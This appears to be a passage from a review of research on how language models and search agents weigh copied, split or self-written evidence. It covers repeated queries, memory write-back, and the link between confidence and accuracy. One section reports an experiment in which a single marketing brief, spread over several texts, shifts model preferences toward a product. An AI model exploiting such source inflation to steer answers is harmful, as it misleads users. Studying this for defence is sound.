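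That ability was not stable across tasks. Another part of the benchmark varied three things together: the observers' past accuracy, the quality of the current evidence, and whether the reports shared an original record. The shared record still had a large effect on GPT-5.4 (70 points) and Claude Opus 4.7 (55 points), but it moved GPT-6 Sol by less than 1 point. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weight a model gives to independence depends on how the evidence is arranged.

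They found the same gap between recognising a fact and using it when they tested past accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B could identify which of two sources had the better record 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the records didn't change its choices at all. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines this gap for medical evidence, where several papers may report on the same trial. In one request, a model identifies which of two new reports has a given relationship to the evidence it already has. In a separate request, it combines the new report with the earlier evidence. The model makes an error if it calls a second report of the same trial independent corroboration. Shao and colleagues report that models made this error, and that recognising the shared trial didn't ensure that they took it into account.

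Shao and colleagues tested still newer models with prompts that contained everything needed for an exact calculation: which source each of six reports came from, how reliable a report was, and how strongly reports from one source depended on each other. The researchers scored whether the models changed the relative weights of united and divided sources as the dependence rose. A model that ignores dependence scores 0, and an exact calculation scores 0.428. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.259, so on average they did respond to dependence. The score can't distinguish between adjusting too little for dependence and being cautious about all evidence.

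Results varied widely around the average. When the reports were in fact independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers that almost exactly matched the correct probabilities, so they could do the arithmetic. Claude Haiku 5.5 did badly when all the reports from a source were pure copies. An instruction to count each source once reduced its average squared error by 0.030, so its error without the instruction must have been at least 0.030, which is the error of a rule that counts all six reports as independent. Haiku therefore did no better than if it had ignored the dependence, even though the prompt had described it explicitly.

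Other recent evaluations have similarly mixed results. In *Copies or Sources?* (2026), Gao and colleagues checked how models combine repeated evidence against exact probabilities, and also tested model-written summaries. Shao and colleagues place it among several studies whose outcomes depended on the model and the setting. The claim that "language models double count" is therefore too broad for current systems. Some models can discount repeats when the prompt makes clear where they came from, but web pages often omit that information.

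### When one text becomes several documents

The way a retrieval system divides a text can also change how much the text influences the answer. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented four 40-word passages from a single document as either one record or four, without changing the words or their order. They measured how likely each of four small open-weight models was to produce the answer the passages supported, compared with the opposite answer.

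Splitting the text into four records raised that likelihood by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. Liu and colleagues also tried expanding a single record from one passage to all four, which added 120 words of new content. Splitting the text had a larger effect than adding the content in seven of eight comparisons. Joining passages from four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points, so a system that merges too many records can hide real corroboration.

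Part of the effect came from how the text was formatted, possibly because four records have more headings and labels than one. To control for this, Liu and colleagues built a version in which both arrangements had six slots, the same labels and the same length. Spreading the text over more slots still had an effect in the same direction in all 16 comparisons, but it shrank to between 1 and 13 points and was clearly above zero in 12 of them. A retrieval system that splits a long page into passages and returns four of them may therefore give that page extra influence, even if the passages don't overlap.

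Outright copying produced larger shifts. Across six models, four copies of one passage moved the preference between the two answers by 9 to 52 points. When three of the models wrote out their answers, copying moved the opening "yes" or "no" by 16 to 21 points, so the effect appeared in written answers as well as in hidden probabilities.

In the last of these experiments, Liu and colleagues invented 48 pairs of competing products and wrote a brief with three facts for the product they wanted to promote in each pair. They turned the brief into four short texts of different genres, as a marketing team might do to fill several websites. For comparison, they wrote four texts based on separate sources: laboratory results, a consumer panel, endurance tests and service records. In both cases, they measured how much the product gained when its texts appeared as four records instead of one.

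| Model | Four texts from one brief | Four texts from separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18 points | −4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +10 points | +5 points |
| Phi-4-mini | +27 points | +16 points |
| Mistral-7B | −4 points | +3 points |

The results behind these averages depend strongly on order. For Qwen3-8B, spreading out the separately sourced texts helped the product by 41 points in one order and hurt it by 50 in the other. With that caveat, in three of the four models, spreading out a single brief helped the advertiser more than spreading out four separate sets of findings.

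## Why do search agents keep returning to the same material?

In the experiments on copied reports, researchers chose the documents and gave them to the model all at once. A search agent gathers its own documents through the queries it writes, so it can create the repetition that later misleads it. For example, the Tarnbrook agent sent a query that brought back pages it had already read. It also stored a summary of those pages and later retrieved the summary as if it were a new document.

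### How often agents repeat a query

Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, examined 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service, between June and December 2025. Just over half of the 3.97 million sessions contained more than one query. For a sample of those sessions, a language model compared each query with the one before it and labelled the change:

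| Change from one query to the next | Share of changes | Overlap between the two sets of results |
|---|---|---|
| New angle on the same topic | 37% | 7% |
| Near-duplicate | 32% | 78% |
| Narrower query | 22% | 23% |
| Broader query | 9% | 23% |

The last column shows the number of documents both searches returned, divided by the number of distinct documents they returned in total. Two searches that return five documents each and share four of them score 4/6, or 67%. An average of 78% therefore means a near-duplicate query typically returned very little new material.

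Agents repeated themselves most when they were looking up facts. Near-duplicates made up 34% of the changes in fact-seeking sessions, and their share rose to 43% by the ninth step. In sessions that called for reasoning, they made up only 18%.

The logs don't include the agents' instructions, notes or final answers, so Ning and colleagues couldn't tell why the repeats occurred. A stuck agent would leave the same trace as one deliberately checking a result or a program automatically resending a request. Whatever the reason, a near-duplicate query was a poor check because the service searches fixed snapshots of the web. A second search could only find a different account if the small change in wording happened to bring one up.

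Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, recorded the queries, results and written reasoning of agents built on small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They compared each query with every earlier query in the same run. The agents often alternated between a substantially new query and an exact copy of an older one, and immediate repeats began at the third search. Pezzuti and colleagues suggest that an agent tries something different, fails, and falls back on an earlier query. People usually give up after two or three reformulations, but one of these agents searched 186 times for a single question. Adding a reranker left the pattern almost unchanged, so better search results may not fix it.

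### Do repeated queries lead to wrong answers?

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) could check whether repetition goes with failure because they knew which searches found something useful and which answers were right. They ran six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had already marked which documents contained evidence for each question. All six agents used the same retriever, which returned five results per search.

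Liu and Zhu counted a query as a repeat if it shared at least 85% of its words with the query just before it, using the same kind of overlap measure as the table above.

| Agent | Correct answers | Repeated queries |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 5.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 0.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 0.8% |
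| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 0.0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.83, where −1 would mean that agents with more repeats were always less accurate. This is a strong correlation, but it is based on six agents. If accuracy and repetition were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

Tongyi DeepResearch first appeared to repeat 4.8% of its queries. Many of those were requests the search software had rejected for being in the wrong format, and leaving them out reduced the figure to 1.5%. The correction doesn't affect the correlation, because Tongyi DeepResearch has the second-highest rate either way.

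Comparing agents on the same question gives weaker support. Agents were 1.9 percentage points less likely to find a document containing the answer for each standard deviation of repetition. Once Liu and Zhu controlled for whether the agent had found such documents, repetition had no further association with wrong answers. The association with retrieval was also no longer significant when they controlled for general differences between the agents, so weaker agents may simply repeat queries more. In a smaller test on the open web with four of the agents, the mix of query changes was the same in correct and incorrect runs.

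Failure to find the answer can also cause repetition. Incorrect runs were about two to three times as long as correct ones, and in roughly half to two-thirds of the incorrect runs, the agent never found a document that contained the answer. An agent that hasn't found such a document has a reason to keep searching, and the longer it searches, the more likely it is to repeat itself.

Agents returned to the same documents much more often than they repeated a query. For each of the six agents, between 20% and 29% of searches found relevant documents but no new ones. This was true even of GLM 5.1, which almost never repeated a query. The Tarnbrook searches show how that can happen. "Tarnbrook footbridge opening year" and "Tarnbrook footbridge history opened" share two of six different words, an overlap of 33%. The third query, "Tarnbrook footbridge 1926", has a 40% overlap with the second. Liu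 and Zhu's test would not count the second or third query as a repeat, although all three searches led to the same volunteer's typing error. The test would also miss the pattern in Pezzuti and colleagues' logs, where agents went back to a query from several steps earlier.

The software around the model also affects how often an agent retrieves the same material. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's o3 model in four agent frameworks, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its context. Searches that returned only web addresses the agent had already seen made up between 4% and 8% of all searches in three frameworks and 44% in the fourth, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. In that framework, a manager agent hands assignments to a search agent, which starts each one without the earlier results in its context. That may explain the difference, though Yen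 and colleagues didn't test it.

None of these studies measured whether returning to the same pages made an agent more confident. They show that agents do return to the same material, which could lead to false confidence, but the evidence that models mistake repeats for additional support comes from the controlled experiments.

### How an early guess shapes later queries

An agent often takes the words for its next query from what it has just read. Ning and colleagues measured this by looking at the words in each query that were not in the previous one:

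share traceable to results = new words that appear in earlier results / all new words

On average, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in pages the agent had already retrieved, and this rose to 78% when the new query narrowed the search. Queries with no new words counted as zero, which lowers the overall average. But some matches must be coincidences, since web pages contain a lot of words and the logs can't show where an agent got a particular word.

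A search agent usually makes progress by borrowing words from what it reads, such as a name it then looks up, but this causes trouble when the name is wrong. Liu and Zhu describe a question about a state bird in which the agent had to identify the state from clues about its capitol building, population growth, governor's marriage and border with a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 misread the border clue as a hint that the state might be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, found a way to make every other clue fit, and answered "Himalayan monal" after 38 searches. Kimi K2.6 tested candidate states against each clue and found the correct answer, Idaho's mountain bluebird, in 37 searches.

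Further searching did not correct GLM 5.1's mistake because a query about Uttarakhand returns pages about Uttarakhand. Those pages can be accurate without containing anything to suggest that the question was about Idaho, so an agent can collect true facts about the wrong candidate indefinitely. Blocking repeated queries wouldn't have helped either, since the agent could search for something new about the same wrong state each time.

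Yen and colleagues developed a test for this kind of fixation. For 300 questions from BrowseComp, the benchmark on which BrowseComp-Plus is based, they used a judge model to decide, from the agent's queries and the correct answer, whether the agent had spent more than half of its calls on the same wrong answer. In one example, the correct answer was a Kenyan actor, but the agent's first query was about a "filipina actress", and it was still searching for people in the Philippines at its 48th and 49th queries. One final answer they show named a Filipino singer who "satisfies every clue", but Yen and colleagues checked four statements and found that the search results did not support two of them.

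Between 6.7% and 9.7% of runs met the test, depending on the framework. Even if all of them ended in a wrong answer, they would make up only 8% to 22% of the failures. Searches too vague to narrow anything down were much more common, affecting 34% to 59% of runs.

In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest point at which each failed run could no longer recover. On BrowseComp, about 78% of failed runs reached that point during exploration, before the agent had a reliable direction. On GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, the figure was about 6%. The 78% presumably includes agents that never found a good candidate as well as those that fixed on a bad one, so it doesn't conflict with Yen and colleagues' lower figure for fixation.

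The same study measured how often agents changed direction. Zhou and colleagues divided each run into stretches of consecutive queries that pursued the same candidate or idea, and calculated

switch rate = (number of stretches − 1) / number of queries

An agent that spends six queries on one candidate and then four on another has a switch rate of 1/10. Agents succeeded in 25% of runs where most queries tested a specific candidate but they rarely switched, and in 26% of runs where they switched often but tested few specific candidates. They succeeded most often when they tested specific candidates and switched frequently. This fits Liu and Zhu's finding that changing direction was not, by itself, associated with accuracy.

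Zhou and colleagues then built HypoSearch, which makes an agent list up to five hypotheses before it commits to one. The system explores each in a separate branch with a limited budget and compares the evidence at the end. On a small version of BrowseComp, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 60.0%. Most of that gain seems to come from making several attempts, because choosing the most confident answer from five ordinary runs reached 58.3%. HypoSearch's clearer advantage was that it used about 29% fewer tool calls than five full runs.

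### Why rewarding the final answer leaves duplicate queries in place

Many developers train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. In a widely used method called GRPO, an attempt's score is

A = (r − average r in the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

where r is the reward, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every part of an attempt receives the same score, including its queries. Suppose two of four attempts give the correct answer, one after two different searches and the other after sending the same query three times. Both get the same positive score, so training reinforces the pointless queries along with the useful ones.

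In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained two small models in this way and tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, skipped searching, repeated a query or made an invalid search in 23.36% of its runs. About 20% of those runs produced the correct answer, compared with 52% of the rest. A hard question can cause both a bad search and a wrong answer, so the gap doesn't measure how much harm bad searches do.

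Wang and colleagues then split the training into two stages. They rewarded the model first for retrieving text that contained the correct answer, and then for giving that answer. This reduced the share of faulty runs from 23.36% to 6.96%. These figures cover all three faults together, so they don't show how much duplicate queries alone declined. They also tried adding a penalty for faults such as duplicate queries, but the simpler reward generally worked better.

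Both rewards are the same whether an answer has several independent sources or several copies of one source. In the retrieval stage, a page that contains the answer earns full reward even if nothing else supports it.

### When an agent retrieves its own notes

Repeated queries return documents that already exist. An agent can also add new documents by storing summaries of what it has read, which is called write-back.

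Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, tested what this does to an old claim. They took 190 questions from four existing datasets and gave each one a wrong "old" answer, which they borrowed from a different question. They then created three versions of the agent's memory:

- In the *once* history, the memory stored the old claim a single time.
- In the *read* history, the agent also retrieved it six times but wrote nothing.
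- In the *write* history, the agent stored a new record derived from the claim after each of the six retrievals.

Next, they added the correct answer to all three, marked as a verified correction, and asked the question. They repeated this with four memory systems. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which wrote the answers, produced these results:

| History | Records added | Echo Density before the correction | Answers that adopted the old claim | Correct answers |
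|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0 | 0.39–0.40 | 0% | 98% |
| Read | 0 | 0.39–0.40 | 0% | 98% |
| Write | 6 | 0.93 | 20–23% | 64–68% |

Reading the old claim six times did not change accuracy, but writing it back lowered accuracy by about 30 points or more, although neither gave the agent any new information.

Echo Density, the measure in the third column, is the share of the retrieved list that one old claim and its descendants occupy, with more weight for records near the top:

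ED = Σ(w_r × b_r × s_r) / Σw_r, where w_r = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

Here r is a record's rank, and b_r is 1 if the record is the old claim or derives from it, and 0 otherwise. The similarity s_r, from 0 to 1, measures how close the record's meaning is to the original claim's.

Suppose the Tarnbrook agent summarises its note about 1926 twice and stores both summaries. The user then finds the 1936 newspaper report and adds the correct date. A later search of the memory might return this list:

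| Rank | Record | Weight w | From the old claim? (b) | Similarity s | w × b × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original note: opened 1926 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Correction: opened 1936 | 0.63 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | Summary of the original note | 0.50 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 4 | Summary of that summary | 0.43 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| 5 | Note about the ferry | 0.39 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column sums to 1.84 and the weights sum to 2.95, so the Echo Density is 0.62. If unrelated notes replaced the two summaries, it would be 1/2.95, or 0.34. Echo Density measures how prominent the old claim is, but not whether the model accepts it. A model could still answer 1936 based on the correction in second place.

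In the experiment, the descendants sometimes pushed the correction off the list. The agent always retrieved the correction in the "once" and "read" histories, but only 69% to 80% of the time in the "write" histories. Even when the agent retrieved it, the correction appeared alongside several records that gave the old answer.

The effect lasted after the writing stopped. Li and colleagues ran 30 more queries that added nothing to the memory, and the average Echo Density stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 in the write histories, compared with about 0.19 in the others. This shows that using the memory doesn't clean it, though the steady average is unsurprising because the stored records did not change between queries.

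The design probably made the old claims unusually easy to retrieve. Each stored record repeated the wording of the question, while the competing records stated that they were unrelated and contained no answer. Real summaries would match later questions less closely. But many of the old answers were absurd, such as "abstract art" for the place a woman had moved from, which should have made them easier to reject. A plausible error such as 1926 might mislead a model more often. Because the researchers planted every old claim, the experiment shows what write-back can do but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

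### Is one record per source enough?

Li and colleagues' remedy leaves the memory unchanged but filters what reaches the model. It first sorts the retrieved records into families, each containing an original record and everything derived from it, and keeps one representative from each. It then excludes records that a verified correction has replaced. Finally, it tells the model to prefer verified evidence and checks the draft answer against that evidence.

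Together, these steps raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0%, and that of a second model, Kimi K2.6, from 78.2% to 91.6%. The starting figures average the read histories, where there was almost nothing to fix, with the write histories. The results for separate parts of the remedy show where DeepSeek's improvement came from:

| What the system does | Correct answers | Answers that adopted the old claim |
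|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 82.5% | 10.6% |
| Keeps one record per family | 65.1% | 9.5% |
| Excludes records that a correction has replaced | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| Does both | 63.7% | 1.2% |
| Does both and prioritises verified evidence | 91.2% | 3.1% |
| Also checks the final answer | 92.0% | 2.8% |

Keeping only one record per family, with no other changes, made accuracy much worse and barely reduced the use of the old claim. One surviving copy of a wrong answer can still mislead the model, and the filter can remove useful records as well as redundant ones. Excluding outdated records almost eliminated the old claim, but accuracy didn't improve until the system gave the model verified evidence. That evidence contained the correct answer, and the final check could copy a short answer directly from it, so part of the gain came from supplying the answer rather than from counting sources properly.

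The remedy therefore depends on a reliable correction. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the full system reduced accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. It also reduced accuracy from 78.5% to 69.0% on a travel-planning task, where the model hadn't been adopting old answers. On shopping and medical questions, where old answers were a problem, it raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

It also needs labels showing which records belong together. The benchmark supplied them, but a real memory system would need provenance records. Mistakes in the labels did little damage in a separate test.

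### Notes from other agents and from the web

When several agents share a memory, one agent can use another's summary as evidence. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) addresses this version of the problem. To an agent, a summary written by another agent may look more like corroboration than its own notes would.

The same thing can happen on the public web. Suppose the user who asked about the Tarnbrook footbridge copies the agent's answer onto a travel site. Another agent may find the page and count it as a further source for 1926. There may be nothing on the page to show that an AI system wrote the answer. A memory system can record what its own agent wrote, but nobody keeps such a record for the whole web.

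We can't tell from the search logs how often agent-written answers turn up in search results. DeepResearchGym searches fixed snapshots and BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection, so an answer that an agent wrote during either study could not appear in later results. On the live web, each published answer adds to the material that later searches can find.

### Does finding a document again make it more credible?

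Some designs don't treat a repeated result as redundant. *TRACE* (2026) counts a document as convergent evidence when searches on separate sub-questions return it. Whether this is justified depends on what the document is being used to support.

Retrieving a document a second time provides little evidence that a statement in it is true. The retriever selected the history society's page because its text matched the query, and the page would have matched about as well if the volunteer had typed 1936. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, because the page was about as likely to turn up again whether its date was right or wrong.

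But a second retrieval can help show that a document is about the right thing. For Chen and colleagues' basketball question, an agent might search once for the 1996 draft and once for the consecutive most-valuable-player awards. Suppose each search returns the right player's page 80% of the time and any given wrong player's page 10% of the time. Finding Steve Nash's page in one search multiplies the odds that he is the answer by 8. Finding it in both multiplies them by 64, if the searches are independent. This is good evidence that the question is about Nash, but it doesn't make his page's account of his career any more reliable.

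The calculation fails if the first result shapes the second query. An agent that has already settled on Allen Iverson might search for "Allen Iverson consecutive MVP awards". That query will probably return Iverson's page even though he doesn't fit the clue, because it contains his name. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1 again. For convergence to count as evidence, the agent has to write its sub-questions before it has a candidate, or keep the candidate's name out of them.

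## Does retrieving more make answers more accurate, or only more confident?

Retrieval makes answers much more accurate when it supplies a fact that the model needs and doesn't know. Extra copies of that fact add almost nothing to accuracy, which barely changed in two experiments that added copies of a useful document. The effect on confidence is less certain, because few researchers have measured it and one way of scoring confidence can make an overconfident system look better.

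### How accurate are answers based on search?

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, gave models five passages for each question from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, answered 58% of 200 questions correctly with the passages and 22% without them. GPT-5.2 answered 69% of 100 questions correctly with the passages. Each model also stated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2's confidence differed from the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) by an average of 0.31.

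That last figure is less informative than it looks, because a model that assigned 100% confidence to every answer would also score 0.31. Its confidence would be off by 1 on the 31% of answers it got wrong and by 0 on the rest.

The accuracy figure should also be read with caution, because large models have already learned many of the facts in HotpotQA. When Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) took away the search tool in *DeepStress*, GPT-5 mini still answered 61% to 69% of a HotpotQA sample correctly, depending on how much reasoning it did. Without search, it scored only 2% on BrowseComp-Plus, where Liu and Zhu's six search agents scored 38% to 74%. The gap between those BrowseComp-Plus scores is a better guide to how much searching helps. The newest models probably do better on both benchmarks.

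Searching for longer doesn't always raise accuracy. When a simulated search engine returned one reliable document per search, GPT-5 mini answered 81% of questions correctly at medium reasoning effort but 63% at high effort. In almost a third of its high-effort runs, it used up its limit of 100 searches without answering. Its wrong answers also fell from 12% at medium effort to 4% at high effort, mainly because it answered fewer questions.

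### Copies, rewrites and genres

To isolate the effect of repetition on accuracy, Ross and colleagues used questions about 100 invented events, which no model could know from training. Without documents, their four models answered only 2% to 4% of the questions correctly. The dataset, FictionalQA, describes each event in 15 documents across five genres: news, social media, corporate documents, encyclopedia entries and blogs. Ross and colleagues kept 1,900 questions that GPT-4o, given one document at a time, could answer from at least one document in every genre.

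Each question had one starting document. The models received between one and five documents, which were either exact copies of the starting document, rewrites of it by another language model, or the starting document plus others from different genres. A judge model then compared each answer with the reference answer.

| Model | 1 document | 5 copies | 5 rewrites | 5 genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
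| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

No number of copies made a significant difference for the two larger models. The smallest model gained 3 to 4 points from two or three copies, but nothing from five. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 3 points lower with five copies than with one.

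Rewriting a document made it slightly less useful. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 73% with the original to 67% with a single rewrite, and five rewrites only brought it back to 72%. Perhaps each rewrite obscures different details, so several together recover most of what one loses. Only the smallest model did significantly better with rewrites than with the original.

Documents in different genres helped every model, and each added document helped a little more. This may have been because one of the added documents stated the answer word for word. Ross and colleagues tested this by removing every document that contained the answer as a phrase. They also removed near matches, in which all n main words of the answer appeared, in any order, within a stretch of 2n − 1 words. For the answer "stabilize soil", this would also remove documents containing "soil stabilization".

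The 8-billion-parameter model answered 42% of the remaining 252 questions correctly with one document, 43% with five copies, 48% with five rewrites and 65% with five genres. The gain therefore doesn't depend on the exact wording of the answer appearing somewhere.

A set of documents from varied genres may help largely because it is likely to include one that is easy for the model to read. Ross and colleagues conclude that diversity of genre itself helps, but their results suggest this simpler reason for much of the gain. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 85% of questions correctly from a single encyclopedia entry but only 62% from a single social media document, and every set of five genres includes an encyclopedia entry. Gemma 3 scored 82% with an encyclopedia entry alone and 80% with all five genres. The comparison is rough because the single-genre figures come from a somewhat larger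 set of questions.

The gain also can't come from independent evidence, because the events never happened and no writer could have gathered information about them separately. The five genres all present the same invention. A search tool that selects for variety of form could have the same effect by returning five versions of one press release.

The experiment was also limited to small models and correct documents that didn't contradict one another, so a copy had no error to spread. These limits explain why copies didn't improve accuracy here, even though they strongly affect which claims models accept in other experiments. Repetition can affect whether a model accepts a claim, but it doesn't help when the model already accepts the document and can't find the answer in it.

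### What a copy displaces

Jain and Vedam got a similar result with real questions. They picked one passage that mattered to the answer, usually one the model had cited, then removed it, duplicated it, or replaced it with an unhelpful passage.

| Change to the five passages | Qwen3 8B correct | GPT-5.2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 69% |
| Key passage removed | 28.5% | 48% |
| Key passage replaced | 27.0% | 49% |
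| Key passage duplicated | 58.5% | 67% |

The copy did change which passages Qwen3 8B reported using. The share of its cited passages from the right articles rose from 82% to 85%, a barely significant difference. GPT-5.2 showed no such change. Jain and Vedam also combined changes in cited passages, answer and confidence into one divergence score, which for Qwen3 8B averaged 0.07 after duplication and 0.63 after removal. They report the 0.07 as highly significant, but the score can't be negative, so even a few small changes raise its average above zero.

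In both experiments, the copies were added without replacing any other documents. When a copy does replace another passage, accuracy doesn't suffer if that passage was useless, but falls by perhaps 20 to 30 percentage points if the passage was the key one for a HotpotQA question. The loss can be larger still when an answer depends on two passages and both are lost. On 51 questions for which Qwen3 8B had both, removing either one lowered the word overlap between its answer and the correct one by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and removing both lowered it by 0.49.

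Making room for more documents is only a partial solution. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) tested three open-weight models with either one relevant document or all 20 that a search had returned. The paper describes the results as comparable, which is mostly true for questions the models could answer from prior knowledge. For questions they couldn't answer alone, accuracy was lower with 20 documents in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Llama 4's accuracy on these questions fell from 80% to 65% on PopQA, a dataset about obscure people and things. Some combinations included only about 40 such questions, so the smaller drops may be due to chance. A real retriever also can't simply return the one relevant document, because that document isn't identified in advance.

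### Ten answers, three ways to score confidence

Suppose that three systems each answer the same ten questions and get six right. They differ only in the confidence they state:

- System A says 60% every time.
- System B says 90% every time.
- System C says 80% for five answers, of which four are right, and 40% for the other five, of which two are right.

Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers that have similar confidence:

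calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. System A's answers form a single group with 60% confidence, and 60% of them are correct, so its error is 0. System B's error is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3.

The Brier score is the average of the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

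For A this is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. The third measure, which Jain and Vedam call confidence error, uses the same distance without squaring it.

| System | Calibration error | Brier score | Confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60% on everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| B: 90% on everything | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| C: 80% or 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Lower is better in every column. A and C are equally well calibrated, but C is more useful because its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects this difference, but calibration error doesn't.

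System B represents System A as it would be if copies raised its confidence without changing its answers. Calibration error and the Brier score both get worse, as they should, but confidence error improves. Raising confidence by d on every answer changes confidence error by d × (share wrong − share right). Any system that is right more than half the time can therefore lower its confidence error by becoming more confident.

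### Confidence that rises without accuracy

Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, measured a model's accuracy and confidence on 2,206 multiple-choice medical questions. They gave the model no document, an explanation supporting the correct answer, or three explanations from unrelated questions. They scaled its probabilities for the answer options to sum to 1 and took the highest as its confidence. To measure calibration error, they used a version that adjusts the groups of answers so that none contains only a few.

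The study reports confidence separately for right and wrong answers. The averages below combine the two, weighted by accuracy, for documents placed before the question.

| Model | Documents | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | None | 52% | 57% | 5.6 |
| Phi-3.5 | Supporting explanation | 86% | 96% | 9.8 |
| Phi-3.5 | Three unrelated | 52% | 85% | 33.7 |
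| Qwen2.5 72B | None | 60% | 63% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Supporting explanation | 90% | 81% | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Three unrelated | 46% | 66% | 20.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 38% | 40% | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | Supporting explanation | 73% | 50% | 22.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | Three unrelated | 32% | 39% | 7.2 |

Phi-3.5 is the clearest case of retrieval raising confidence without improving accuracy. Three explanations unrelated to the question raised its average confidence by 28 points and left its accuracy unchanged. Qwen2.5 72B became slightly more confident while its accuracy fell by 15 points. Llama 2's confidence barely changed, so the effect isn't universal. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that unrelated documents rarely raise confidence, and they regard Phi and Qwen as good at recognising relevant ones. Both models were indeed more confident with the supporting explanation than with unrelated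 ones, but Phi-3.5 was also far more confident with unrelated explanations than with none.

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but not which of the two is higher. Llama 2's error rose tenfold with the supporting explanation because its average confidence was 50% while it was right 73% of the time. A report that retrieval "worsened calibration" may therefore mean that accuracy improved more than confidence did.

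The nine models are old, couldn't reason before answering, and had no option to decline. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, dropped from 59% to 21% when given any document, relevant or not, which looks more like a problem with the prompt than a response to evidence.

More recent evidence comes from Yeh and Li, who measured the probability that a model gave to its own written answer. They averaged the log-probability of its tokens:

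s = (1/T) × Σ log P(token t | everything before it)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. Relevant documents raised this average significantly in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The rise appeared for all three models on TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, and on StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions needing several steps. It never appeared on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. There Llama 4's average moved noticeably in the other direction, although the test looked only for increases.

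Yeh and Li included only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without documents, so the extra confidence was in correct answers and accuracy could not improve. The extra confidence also partly reflects wording, because a document that contains the words of the answer makes those words more likely, regardless of the model's stated certainty.

### Misleading passages and a surer tone

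Testing whether documents can overturn a model's knowledge requires questions that the model answers correctly on its own. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 49. Each model then answered again with three passages. Clean passages came from Wikipedia. For the misleading ones, Yigit-Sert had a language model write plausible explanations that contradicted the correct answer.

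| Passages | Known answers lost, GPT-4o | Known answers lost, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 clean | 38% | 42% |
| 2 clean, 1 misleading | 42% | 48% |
| 1 clean, 2 misleading | 46% | 58% |
| 3 misleading | 57% | 56% |

With only clean passages (the first row), the models lost about two-fifths of the answers they had known. Replacing all three passages with misleading ones increased the loss by only another 19 points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatic search sometimes returned noisy or incomplete evidence. The grading may also have contributed, because it counted any answer that didn't state the right fact as incorrect, which would include a cautious reply such as "the passages don't say."

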